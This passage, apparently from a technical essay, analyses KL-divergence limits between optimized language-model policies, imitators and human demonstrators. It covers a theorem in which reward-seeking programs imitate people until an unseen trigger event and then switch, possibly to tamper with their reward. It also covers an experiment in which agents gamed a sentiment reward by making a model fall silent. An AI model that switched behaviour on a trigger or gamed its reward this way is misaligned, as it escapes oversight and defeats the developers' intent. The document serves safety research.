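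KL(I‖H) can also be bounded, under further assumptions. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the bound from Tiapkin and colleagues with a bound on KL(clone‖expert) that also shrinks like 1/N. The expert must give every action a positive probability, so the bound does not apply if there are actions that people never take. The bound also contains a factor C, the largest ratio, over all states, of the clone's probability of reaching a state to the expert's. For a language model, the state is the text so far, so C is the largest factor by which the imitator overestimates the probability of any beginning of a reply. The bound is therefore small only if C is small or N is large enough to compensate. Even a small bound on KL(I‖H) would not combine cleanly with a bound on KL(P‖I).

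### An imitator that weighs every program

In a paper presented at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Cohen and colleagues proved that overestimation remains a problem even for an ideal imitator with plenty of data.

Their imitator is Bayesian. It starts with a weighted list of hypotheses about the demonstrator, each of which gives probabilities for the next action after any history. After every human action, the imitator multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to one. It predicts the next action by taking the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

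The list contains every computer program that can produce such probabilities. A program of L bits starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so each additional bit halves the weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed this scheme, now called Solomonoff induction, in the 1960s. It formalizes Occam's razor, because simple explanations have short programs and so start with more weight.

Because the imitator averages over programs, KL(H‖I) is easy to bound. If H is one of the programs and is L bits long, the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−L) times its probability under H. The natural logarithm of H/I is therefore at most L·ln 2, and so is its average under H, which is KL(H‖I). For a million-bit program, KL(H‖I) is at most about 693,000 nats over an unlimited future, so the average divergence per action approaches zero.

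This argument does not require H to be human, so the imitator is also close to any other policy with a short program whose weight the data have not lowered. Theorem 1 in the paper constructs reward-seeking programs whose weights the data cannot lower relative to those of ordinary programs.

### A switch that the data cannot rule out

Suppose the company's old correspondence ends in December 2026. One program on the list writes replies much as the staff do. Another runs the same code until the first letter of 2027 and then writes whatever earns the most reward. Both programs give identical probabilities to every reply in the archive, so correspondence from before 2027 cannot distinguish them. Their weights differ only because the program with the switch is longer.

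The proof applies this construction to every program at once. It uses an event E that has never happened and that a short program can recognize. Cohen and colleagues' example is a life history after which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. Every program on the list has a twin that behaves identically until E happens. The twin then searches for a policy with an expected reward above a target v, which can be anything below the maximum, and follows that policy.

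The twin needs extra code to recognize E, compute the reward, stop the search, and connect these parts. Let Δ be the length of this extra code in bits. The twin's starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original program's. The two make the same predictions until E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays the same however many human actions the imitator sees. Summing over all programs shows that the twins hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight when E happens.

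All the twins now follow the same reward-seeking policy, P. For every possible sequence of actions after E, therefore,

$$I(\text{actions})\ge 2^{-\Delta}P(\text{actions}),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,I)\le\Delta\,\ln 2.$$

The theorem in the 2024 preprint gives Δ/ln 2 instead, which is about twice as large and so still a valid bound. The inequality on the left holds for every sequence, so the max-divergence D_∞(P‖I) is also at most Δ·ln 2. Replacing KL with a stricter divergence would exclude this policy only if the limit were below Δ·ln 2.

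The proof does not depend on what the demonstrations contain. Even if the demonstrators were scrupulous and the policy after E did things that none of them would ever do, the optimization gap would be no larger than the description length of the switch. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could secure the maximum reward permanently by interfering with the process that sets its reward. Such an agent can imitate until E happens, without adding to KL(P‖I), and then use its whole KL allowance on the switch.

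If the switch took 1,000 bits, it would add at most 693 nats of divergence. That is far above the 5-nat limit in the running example, so the theorem does not prove that such a tight limit would fail. But the theorem limits divergence over the agent's whole lifetime. At 0.05 nats per token and 400 tokens per reply, an agent's total allowance would reach 693 nats within 35 replies.

The theorem also differs from most conversational models in treating the agent's lifetime as one long episode, with the imitator conditioning on all of it. Once the agent has switched, its own reward-seeking actions become part of the history and raise the weight of the twins. The imitator then predicts more of the same behavior, so continuing adds very little divergence. A model that starts every conversation with an empty history would have to make the switch again each time. Each conversation would then need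 enough divergence for the whole switch, which is harder under a tight limit.

### Why more data helps so slowly

Cohen and colleagues describe the theorem as independent of the amount of training data. The amount still matters indirectly, because E must be an event that does not appear in the data. As the data grow, they include more kinds of event, so the simplest event still missing becomes more complex and the penalty for the switch rises.

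Proposition 2 in the paper shows how slow this increase is. At any time t, some events have not yet happened but will happen later. As t increases, the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as log log t.

The proof uses the event "the time is now T", which is always new when it first becomes true. Describing this event takes about as many bits as describing the number T. Most large numbers need long descriptions, but beyond any given point there are some with very short ones, such as a million to the power of a million. So there is always some future moment with a short description.

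That moment may be extremely far away, so the proposition is weaker than it looks for an agent with a limited life. For such an agent, a simpler calculation shows that new events still have short descriptions, even without the proposition's extremely slow growth. Describing any particular moment among the first billion takes about 30 bits (21 nats) plus a small overhead, and a thousand times more data would add only 10 bits.

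The length of the search's stopping rule can also grow with the data. The search uses the target v multiplied by the probability that the Bayesian model assigned to the history so far. That probability is tiny for a long history, and specifying even its order of magnitude takes a number of bits roughly proportional to the logarithm of the history's length. Cohen and colleagues note that v is adjustable, so we can choose a value that makes the product a simple number, though this may lower the target slightly.

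The paper compares the result with the experience of self-driving car companies, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The comparison supports the claim that new events are common, but it is weaker evidence about whether a trained network would respond to a new event by giving noticeable probability to a reward-seeking plan.

That gap is the main weakness of the theorem as a prediction about real systems. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, because it would have to evaluate every possible program. A neural network has finitely many parameters, and its training process may never represent "imitate people until 2027, then seek reward" as a separate possibility. The theorem also proves only that a near-optimal policy close to the imitator exists, and a real training algorithm might not find it. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction is a formal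 model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction, so if it fails, we should worry about machine learning systems as they become more careful and open-minded.

### The silent teachers

The experiment with the silent teachers tests part of this argument on a real language model. Mixtral-8x7B is the imitator and also writes the student's lines. Mistral AI released it in December 2023, and the experiment's preprint is from October 2024, so the evidence concerns a much weaker system than those of 2026.

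A separate classifier, DistilBERT, scores the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent's total reward is the sum of these scores over a 256-token episode. An empty reply earns a neutral 0.5. If both speakers say nothing, each exchange uses very few tokens, so many more exchanges fit into the episode and the neutral scores add up to a large total.

Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but could not find a good value for it. When the penalty was weak, the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed it, and when the penalty was strong enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. The abrupt change in the table of λ values suggests one way this could happen.

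They switched to a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats of divergence from the imitator per episode. At each token, the agent's network outputs a distribution and the fraction of the remaining divergence to use. The program then mixes this distribution with the imitator's until the divergence matches that amount. Training lasted 6 million steps, and the limit rose from zero to its final value during the first 3 million.

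Besides moving to silence early, the 20-nat agents used some of their permitted KL divergence to switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges. The 10-nat limit was too small for agents to change the spacing or make silence certain, but they used almost all of it trying. Mixtral conditions on the transcript so far, so after a few empty turns it predicts more empty turns. This is the same mechanism as in the theorem, where reward-seeking actions raise the weight of the reward-seeking programs.

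It also explains why empty replies did not become rarer in the longer conversations. The agents trained for another 3 million steps on 512-token episodes for these conversations, so more of each transcript came after the move to silence.

To see whether optimization had made the teacher worse, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the more heavily optimized teacher won, with 95% confidence intervals:

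| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3 ± 4.1 | 29.0 ± 5.1 |
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3 ± 3.6 | 4.0 ± 2.2 |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7 ± 4.3 | 14.3 ± 4.0 |

The less optimized teacher won clearly in every comparison. Few agents were trained, so the narrow intervals probably reflect the number of transcripts more than the variation between training runs. The judge, GPT-3.5-turbo, is old by current standards, but detecting that a teacher has stopped talking hardly requires a strong model.

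### Estimating the distance from the silent teacher to people

None of these measurements gives KL(P‖H), because nobody knows the probabilities of the process that produced Mixtral's training data. Cohen and colleagues therefore estimate it indirectly. If the agent always shows some pattern of behavior, KL(P‖H) is at least −ln H(pattern). Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, KL(P‖H) exceeds 10 nats if fewer than one in 22,000 comparable human conversations shows the pattern. They think it implausible that even one in 22,000 contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that the agent is probably more than 10 nats from the data source, although it is at most 10 nats from Mixtral.

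The conclusion is plausible, but the threshold of one in 22,000 is right only for an agent that always shows the pattern, and the 10-nat agents achieved silence only some of the time. By the two-outcome formula for a single event, an agent that shows the pattern in 80% of conversations must be more than 10 nats away only if humans show it in fewer than one in 500,000. For an agent that shows it in half of conversations, the threshold is about one in two billion. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on how consistent the agents were and on what counts as the pattern.

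It also depends on what the training data contained. The web has blank worksheets, unfinished scripts and broken transcripts in which a speaker's name appears with nothing after it. If those were common enough, Mixtral's probability for silence could be accurate, and the mistake would be treating all web text as a trusted demonstrator. That would still be bad for a developer who wanted a helpful teacher, but Mixtral would not have overestimated the probability of silence.

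The experiment also leaves out a step of the theory. In the theorem, a near-optimal policy has a small KL(P‖I) because a short program can search for high reward. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward function, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether reward-optimal behavior tends to be simple. They did observe that an agent can steer a real imitator into a simple pattern and stay there with a modest KL(P‖I).

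They see this as a possible explanation for a finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who optimized policies for an imperfect reward while tracking a separate "true" reward. As a policy moved away from the imitator, its true reward rose and then fell. If imitators give too much probability to simple, unhelpful behavior, an optimizer will find some of it at only a moderate KL(P‖I).

### Replies and later work

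No one seems to have replicated the experiment with a newer model. A replication would be informative whatever its result, because a better imitator may rule out silence more firmly, but a better optimizer may find other patterns that the imitator does not rule out.

In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader objected that a penalty for departing from human behavior stops working as soon as someone wants a system to do what people cannot. Another added that rewards may generalize further than behavior. People can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if the steps that led to the result look nothing like their own actions. In the paper, Cohen and colleagues concede that staying close to human behavior could limit superhuman performance, and they aim for a system that is somewhat better than people and avoids catastrophe.

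A commenter compared the silent teachers with adversarial examples in image recognition, where a tiny change to a picture makes a classifier fail, and suggested applying the KL penalty at several scales, for example to a summary of a conversation as well as to its tokens. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between summaries cannot exceed the divergence between full texts, so a 10-nat limit on summaries would add nothing to a 10-nat limit on texts. A limit of 0.1 nats on summaries might add a lot, since a policy could vary its wording freely while its summaries stayed ordinary. The penalty would still measure divergence from the imitator's summaries, so any overestimates in them would carry over.

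The forum post *How load-bearing is KL divergence from a known-good base* makes a more optimistic case. It traces how policy optimization methods came to limit changes in action probabilities, and argues that this makes a bizarre route to high reward less likely unless similar actions have already succeeded. Many of these methods limit how far each update moves the policy instead of its distance from a fixed imitator, so many small updates could still move it far. One reply to the post argues that the KL penalty mainly keeps individual sentences natural and does little to restrain long-term plans, so a model could exploit its reward function in well-written paragraphs. The chain rule supports part of this reply, since a policy can change a plan at a few decisive tokens and otherwise write much as the imitator would.

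*ARMOR* (2026) also reports that, in practice, penalizing KL(P‖reference) was not enough to make reinforcement learning of language models both stable and productive. Its experiments used the best model so far as the reference, because performance deteriorated quickly when the reference was the original base model. A developer who replaces the reference in this way no longer directly limits the distance to the original imitator, so the reward guarantee at the start of this section would have to use the divergence from people to the new reference.

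Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, and they show that limiting total variation would work less well than limiting KL. Cohen has since tried changing the optimizer instead. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) study a Bayesian agent whose actual rewards lie between 0 and 1 but whose world model allows a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of high rewards, the agent has much to lose and little to gain from a novel scheme, so it becomes averse to trying one.

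## Converting both gaps to total variation or Hellinger distance

Bounds on KL(P‖I) and KL(H‖I) let us bound the total variation or Hellinger distance between the policy and humans, though not KL(P‖H). Both distances satisfy the triangle inequality, and both are small whenever the KL divergence is small. We can therefore convert each KL bound into a bound on the same distance and add the results.

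### Pinsker's inequality

Pinsker's inequality converts KL to TV. For any distributions A and B,

$$\mathrm{TV}(A,B)\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B)/2}.$$

*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) credits Pinsker with the first bound relating KL and TV, in 1964, and lists several sharper versions found since. *KL Before and After Mixing* (2026) gives a short proof that KL(A‖B) is at least 2·TV². Suppose the event whose probability differs most between A and B has probability p under A and q under B, so that TV is |p − q|. By the data-processing inequality, KL(A‖B) is at least the two-outcome divergence between p and q. As a function of p, this two-outcome divergence and its first derivative are both zero at p = q, and its second derivative is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is at least 4. The two-outcome divergence is therefore at least 2(p − q)², which is 2·TV².

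Applying the inequality to both gaps gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,H)\le\mathrm{TV}(P,I)+\mathrm{TV}(I,H)\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,I)/2}+\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,I)/2}.$$

After the conversion, a bound on each KL in either direction is enough, because TV(H,I) equals TV(I,H). Likelihood training controls KL(H‖I), while a chain from P through I to H would otherwise need KL(I‖H).

If both gaps are 0.02 nats, each term is √0.01 = 0.1, and the TV between policy and staff is at most 0.2. The two KL bounds therefore combine into a bound on TV, but that bound can't generally be converted back to KL. Berend, Harremoës and Kontorovich (2012), in *Minimum KL-divergence on complements of $L_1$ balls*, note that no general inequality bounds KL from above in terms of TV. They mention that, under some conditions, KL(A‖B) is at most 2·TV·ln(1/η), where η is the probability of the least likely outcome under B.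 For text, η is tiny, so this limit is very loose. If the staff's least likely 400-token reply has a probability of e^(−4000), a TV of 0.2 limits KL(P‖H) only to 1,600 nats.

### Gaps of several nats

At 5 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives √2.5, or 1.58. TV never exceeds 1, so the inequality gives no information there or at any divergence above 2 nats. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality does better for large divergences:

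$$\mathrm{TV}(A,B)\le\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B)}}.$$

The Bretagnolle–Huber bound is below 1 for every finite KL. According to *On $f$-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's inequality is tighter up to 1.594 nats and Bretagnolle–Huber is tighter above that. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound is 0.9966 at 5 nats and 0.99998 at 10 nats, so adding even a small second term can push the total above 1, the maximum total variation. In the running example, the imitation gap of 0.0001 nats adds 0.007 by Pinsker's inequality, which brings the total for a 5-nat policy to 1.004.

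When both gaps are ln 2, or 0.69 nats, no inequality that uses only those gaps can bound TV(P,H) below 1. Suppose the imitator's possible replies fall into two classes that it produces equally often. Let the policy P be the imitator conditioned on one class, and let the staff's distribution H be the imitator conditioned on the other. Both gaps are then ln 2, but the policy and the staff never write the same reply, so TV(P,H) is 1.

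The classes need not have equal probability. If P's class has probability e^(−5) under the imitator, the optimization gap is 5 nats and the imitation gap is only 0.0068 nats, yet P and H still don't overlap. If the optimization gap is 10 nats, an imitation gap of 0.000045 nats is enough for P and H not to overlap. In general, upper bounds of a on KL(P‖I) and b on KL(H‖I) rule out complete disagreement only if e^(−a) + e^(−b) exceeds 1. The imitator must assign at least e^(−a) of its probability to the policy's replies and at least e^(−b) to the staff's, and if the two sets don't overlap, these shares can't add up to more than 1.

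### What a bound on total variation covers

If TV(P,H) is at most 0.2, the policy's probability of any event is within 0.2 of the staff's. Its average on any score between 0 and 1 is also within 0.2 of theirs, so if the staff average 0.7 on such a measure of quality, the policy averages at least 0.5. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that for text generation, the largest possible shortfall in the average of such a score is exactly the TV.

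A TV bound applies even to scores that nobody has written down, such as how well a reply serves the customer in the long run, whereas the reward guarantee for penalized optimization applies only to the reward function used in training.

The TV bound is much weaker for rare events. A TV of 0.2 would let the policy reveal another customer's address in 20% of its replies. To keep that rate near one in a million with this bound, a developer would need a TV of one in a million, which means half a trillionth of a nat for each gap if the two are equal. Catastrophic actions are usually the ones people take least often, so a TV bound of any realistic size fails to rule out most of what a safety guarantee is meant to prevent.

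### Sequences

The divergences in these inequalities are totals over a whole reply, so a developer who measures KL per token should add up the per-token values before taking the square root. Suppose a reply has 400 tokens, each with an expected divergence of 0.0001 nats. By the chain rule the total is 0.04 nats, and Pinsker's inequality gives a TV of at most about 0.14 for the whole reply. Applying the inequality to each token first gives a bound of 0.0071 per token, and these add up to 2.8, which is useless because TV can't exceed 1.

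Adding the per-token divergences and then taking the square root never gives a looser bound than taking each token's square root and then adding. If each of T tokens contributes ε nats, the first method gives √(Tε/2) and the second gives T·√(ε/2), which is larger by a factor of √T. If a single token accounts for the whole divergence, the two bounds are equal.

Working with totals also avoids having to compare the gaps token by token. A triangle inequality for each token would need both gaps to be measured on the same partial replies, but one is measured on the policy's partial replies and the other on people's. This difference no longer matters once we convert each total to a TV between distributions over whole replies.

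Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) use this order in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* to turn a bound on KL(H‖I) for whole sequences into a bound on the reward an imitator loses. The requirement is still demanding, because keeping the divergence of a 400-token reply below 2 nats requires an average below 0.005 nats per token.

### Hellinger distance

The conversion to Hellinger distance follows from two facts about Rényi divergences: D_½(A‖B) is at most KL(A‖B), and it equals −2·ln(1 − Hel²/2). Rearranging gives

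$$\mathrm{Hel}(A,B)^2\le 2\left(1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(A\|B)/2}\right)\le\mathrm{KL}(A\,\|\,B),$$

and the triangle inequality then gives

$$\mathrm{Hel}(P,H)\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,I)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,I)}.$$

For sequences, adding over tokens before taking the square root again gives the tighter bound.

If each gap is 0.02 nats, the Hellinger distance between policy and staff is at most 0.283. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) gives the conversion TV ≤ Hel·√(1 − Hel²/4), so TV is at most 0.28. Pinsker's inequality gave 0.2, so converting through Hellinger distance gives a looser bound for common events.

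The Hellinger bound is better for rare events. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) states the data-processing inequality for a broad family of divergences that includes squared Hellinger distance. For a single event E, this implies that √P(E) is at most √H(E) + Hel(P,H). If the staff never cause E, then P(E) is at most Hel², which is 0.08 in the example instead of 0.2. The advantage grows as the gaps shrink. With 0.0002 nats on each side, the upper bound on how often the policy causes E is 2% of replies using TV and 0.08% using Hellinger.

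At 5 nats this advantage is gone, because the squared distance between policy and imitator can be as high as 1.84 out of a maximum of 2.

### A guarantee for likelihood training

Hellinger distance has another advantage, which is that researchers can bound it directly for an imitator trained by maximum likelihood. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, consider a developer who chooses from M candidate models the one that gives the highest likelihood to N complete demonstrations. If one of the candidates is H itself, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

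$$\mathrm{Hel}(H,I)^2\le\frac{2\ln(M/\delta)}{N}.$$

The bound does not require the models to give every action some minimum probability, as bounds on KL(H‖I) generally do. Squared Hellinger distance is at most 2 even when KL(H‖I) is infinite. Combined with a limit on KL(P‖I), the guarantee gives

$$\mathrm{Hel}(P,H)\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,I)}+\sqrt{2\ln(M/\delta)/N}.$$

More demonstrations shrink only the second term, so the optimization gap sets a limit that no amount of human data can improve.

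The formula does not include the length of the demonstrations, although M can depend on it. With a model that uses the same parameters at every position, as a transformer does, longer text does not increase the number of candidates. If each position had its own separate model, ln M would grow in proportion to the length.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. They trained imitators on expert runs of different lengths and measured how much reward the imitators lost, scaled so that longer runs did not count for more. For a given number of demonstrations, the loss did not grow with run length, and in the Atari game it fell slightly. Results from their simplified language generation experiments were mostly consistent with this, though less clear.

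The formula gives a very pessimistic estimate of the gap for large networks. If we count every setting of a billion 16-bit parameters as a candidate, ln M is about 11 billion, and the formula requires 2.2 trillion demonstrations for a squared distance of 0.01. Finer ways of counting give much smaller estimates for simple models, such as roughly d/N for a linear model with d parameters.

### When no candidate matches people exactly

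The more serious problem is the assumption that H is one of the candidates. Human writing is too varied for any existing network to reproduce exactly, and when H is not among the candidates, likelihood training can produce a poor imitator.

Suppose the company has two candidate models for 400-token replies. The precise model matches the staff except in the 1% of replies that they write in Welsh. It writes in Welsh as often as they do but gives each token of their Welsh replies a tenth of the probability they give it. Its TV from the staff is about 0.01, and KL(H‖I) is 0.01 × 400 × ln 10, or 9.2 nats. The vague model writes replies like the staff's 0.67% of the time and nonsense otherwise. Its TV from the staff is 0.993, but KL(H‖I) is 5 nats. With enough data, likelihood training favors the vague model because its KL is lower.

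*The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm* (2026) shows that KL(A‖B) is within a constant multiple of the squared Hellinger distance exactly when the contribution to KL from outcomes with A/B above 4 is also within a constant multiple of that distance. This condition fails for the precise model because nearly all of the 9.2 nats comes from Welsh replies, where H/I is enormous.

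Rohatgi and colleagues show that the damage can grow with length even when every candidate gives reasonable probabilities. In one of their constructions, the best candidate has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from H, but likelihood training picks one whose squared distance is proportional to ε²T, up to a constant ceiling. They also prove that if the human probability of a token is never more than W times any candidate's, the chosen candidate's squared distance is at most roughly T·ln(W)/δ times the best candidate's, plus a term that shrinks with more data.

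A different estimator avoids the growth by replacing the logarithm of the likelihood ratio with a bounded function, so that a few very unlikely replies cannot dominate the choice. But it must compare every pair of candidates over complete sequences, which makes it impractical for large networks. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that a broad class of methods that fit each token separately must multiply the squared distance by a factor proportional to T in the worst case. In that case, however, the best candidate's squared distance is 2^(−T), which is far too small to notice for a 400-token reply, so the theorem is weak evidence that ordinary training amplifies errors of a practical size.

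Xu, Yuan and Zhan argue that the growth comes from the choice of metric. They measure both the best candidate and the trained imitator by KL(H‖I), the quantity that training minimizes, and find that the imitator's gap is within a constant factor of the best candidate's at any length. KL has an exact chain rule, while adding squared Hellinger distances over tokens can overstate the distance for the whole sequence by a factor of the sequence length T. The error from limited data still grows in proportion to T, which they prove is unavoidable. They also assume a limit on how far any candidate can underestimate the probability of a human token.

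For composition, though, their guarantee is useful only if some candidate has a small KL(H‖I) over the whole reply. In the Welsh example, training finds the candidate with the lower KL, as guaranteed, but this is the vague candidate, and its KL of 5 nats converts to a TV bound of 0.9966.

### Bounding one event directly

A company that fears one particular event A does not need a bound on every event at once. It can apply the data-processing inequality to A alone. Write p for P(A) and q for I(A). The two-outcome divergence between them is at least p·ln(1/q) − ln 2, because the terms that involve only p never fall below −ln 2 and the remaining term is not negative. As Gerchinovitz and colleagues show, it follows that

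$$P(A)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,I)+\ln 2}{\ln(1/I(A))}.$$

If people never do A, the same inequality applied to H and I shows that −ln(1 − I(A)) is at most KL(H‖I), and therefore

$$I(A)\le 1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,I)}.$$

When the imitation gap is small, the right side is approximately equal to the gap. Together, the two steps bound P(A) using only the two KL divergences, each in the direction that developers already control.

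The table compares this event bound with the sum from Pinsker's inequality, for an event that people never cause:

| KL(H‖I) | Pinsker sum, KL(P‖I) = 1 | Event bound, KL(P‖I) = 1 | Event bound, KL(P‖I) = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.778 | 0.367 | none |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.714 | 0.184 | 0.618 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.708 | 0.123 | 0.412 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.707 | 0.061 | 0.206 |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 0.707 | 0.031 | 0.103 |

As the imitation gap shrinks, the Pinsker sum stops improving at 0.707, the contribution of the optimization gap. The event bound keeps falling, but only with the logarithm of the imitation gap, so halving the bound requires squaring the gap. If the gap is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, reducing it from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² takes a million times as many demonstrations. To keep the probability of A below one in a million for a policy with a 5-nat optimization gap, the imitator's probability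 of A would have to be about e^(−5,700,000).

This slowness comes from the problem itself, because the policies that raise A as far as the limit allows come very close to the bound. In the running example, the bound for a 5-nat limit is 0.618, and the reward-seeking policy reaches 0.615. When people occasionally cause A, their own rate is a floor that even a perfect imitator cannot lower.

The constant ln 2 makes the bound loose when the optimization gap is small. If KL(P‖I) is 0.01 nats and I(A) is 10⁻⁴, the formula gives a bound of 0.076, but solving the two-outcome inequality numerically gives 0.0038. A developer with a small gap should therefore use the numerical solution.

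Gerchinovitz and colleagues also extend the data-processing step from events to averages of any quantity between 0 and 1. A company could therefore replace the event A with a score from 0 to 1 for how harmful a reply is, and the same formula would bound the policy's average score in terms of the imitator's.

### Total variation as a limit on optimization

Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting TV(P,I) instead of KL(P‖I) during optimization would be a poor choice, even with a perfect imitator. A TV limit would simplify the bound. Because TV distances add, the distance from policy to people would be at most the limit plus TV(I,H), with no conversion of the optimization gap. But by their Theorem 2, the policy that earns the most reward within a given TV limit takes an action more often than the imitator does only if that action is reward-optimal, meaning that no other action leads to a higher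 expected reward.

The proof is by contradiction. If the best policy gave some suboptimal action more probability than the imitator does, a small amount of that probability could be moved to an optimal action. Lowering the suboptimal action's probability would bring the policy closer to the imitator by at least as much as raising the optimal action's probability could move it away. The new policy would therefore stay within the limit and earn more reward, so the original policy could not have been the best.

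For example, suppose the imitator matches the staff exactly and the reward function gives its highest score to a reply the staff would never send. Under a TV limit of 0.1, the optimal policy sends that reply 10% of the time and takes the probability from the lowest-scoring replies. TV depends only on how much probability moves, so moving it to a reply the staff never send counts the same as moving it to a common one. KL also depends on the ratio between the new probability and the old one. Under a KL limit of 0.02 nats, which implies the same TV limit of 0.1 by Pinsker's inequality, the policy could never send the reply. Even if the staff sent it once in a trillion letters, the policy could send it only about 0.1% of the time.

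The theorem matters only if reward-optimal behavior is bad, which is the case Cohen and colleagues have in mind. It also describes a policy that has reached the optimum, whereas a training run that stops early may raise the probability of actions whose reward is good but not optimal. Neither qualification is a reason to limit TV instead of KL during optimization. A developer who wants bounds that can be added across the two gaps can limit KL during optimization and convert the result to TV afterwards.

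## Bounding the imitation gap in Rényi divergence

The conversions to total variation and Hellinger distance left KL(P‖H) itself unbounded. A developer can bound it by keeping the usual limit on KL(P‖I) and demanding a stronger imitation guarantee, a bound on the Rényi divergence D_α(I‖H) at some order α above 1. The two then compose cleanly:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,H)\le\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,I)+D_\alpha(I\,\|\,H).$$

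At α = 2 the right side is 2·KL(P‖I) + D_2(I‖H). As α grows, the coefficient of KL(P‖I) falls toward 1 and the right side tends to KL(P‖I) + D_∞(I‖H). The inequality is a limiting case of a weak triangle inequality for Rényi divergences.

### The weak triangle inequality

Take an order β above 1 and two numbers u and v, both above 1, with 1/u + 1/v = 1. For any three distributions,

$$D_\beta(P\,\|\,H)\le\frac{\beta-1/u}{\beta-1}\,D_{u\beta}(P\,\|\,I)+D_{v(\beta-1)+1}(I\,\|\,H).$$

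Both orders on the right are higher than β, and the factor in front of the first term is above 1, whereas an ordinary triangle inequality would have order β throughout and no factor. For example, u = v = 2 and β = 2 give D_2(P‖H) ≤ 1.5·D_4(P‖I) + D_3(I‖H). To bound the policy's divergence from people at order 2, we need bounds at orders 4 and 3.

The proof uses Hölder's inequality, by which the sum of products f·g is at most (Σf^u)^{1/u}·(Σg^v)^{1/v} for nonnegative f and g. We start from the sum inside D_β(P‖H), then divide and multiply each term by the same power of I:

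$$\sum_x P^{\beta}H^{1-\beta}=\sum_x\frac{P^{\beta}}{I^{\beta-1/u}}\cdot\frac{I^{\beta-1/u}}{H^{\beta-1}}\le\left(\sum_x P^{u\beta}I^{1-u\beta}\right)^{1/u}\left(\sum_x I^{v(\beta-1)+1}H^{-v(\beta-1)}\right)^{1/v}.$$

The sum over P and I on the right is the one in the definition of the Rényi divergence of order uβ, and the sum over I and H is the one for order v(β − 1) + 1. Taking logarithms and dividing by β − 1 gives the result.

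Mironov proved this general version in *Rényi Differential Privacy* (2017) and pointed to related lemmas in domain adaptation and lattice cryptography. Domain adaptation studies how well a predictor trained on data from some sources does on data from elsewhere, and *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Renyi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) analyzes the case of several sources. Lattice cryptography builds codes from hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mironov applied the inequality to privacy. Suppose that changing one person's record moves an algorithm's output distribution by at most ε at order α, with α at least 4. If two datasets differ in two records, a dataset halfway between them plays the role of I, and Mironov's bound is 3ε at order α/2. For the max-divergence, which obeys the ordinary triangle inequality, the bound would be 2ε with no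 change of order.

### The case of a KL limit

A developer who penalizes KL(P‖I) controls the optimization gap only at order 1, so the order uβ must come down to 1. Let β = 1 + ε and 1/u = 1 − ε/(α − 1). For every small ε, the factor equals α/(α − 1) and the order of the second term equals α. As ε shrinks to zero, β and uβ both approach 1, which gives the inequality at the start of this section.

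Altschuler and Chewi (2024) derive the α = 2 case this way in *Shifted Composition III* and use it to study sampling algorithms. Their problem also has three distributions: the algorithm's output, the output of an idealized process it approximates, and the target that process would eventually reach.

Mironov notes that KL(P‖I) can be finite while the Rényi divergence is infinite at every order above 1. In that case, the first term does not converge to KL(P‖I) in the limit. A second derivation avoids this small difficulty and shows why the imitation guarantee must take this form.

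### Why the guarantee needs an exponential moment

The second derivation uses the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For any function g that assigns a number to each reply,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,I)\ge\mathbb{E}_{P}[g]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[e^{g}\right].$$

We can prove the formula by multiplying each probability I(x) by e^{g(x)} and rescaling the results to sum to one. The KL divergence from P to this reweighted distribution equals KL(P‖I) − E_P[g] + ln E_I[e^g], and it can't be negative. The two sides are equal when P is the reweighted distribution.

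Now let g = (α − 1)·ln(I/H). The average of e^g over the imitator's replies is the average of (I/H)^{α−1}, whose logarithm is (α − 1)·D_α(I‖H) by definition. Rearranging gives

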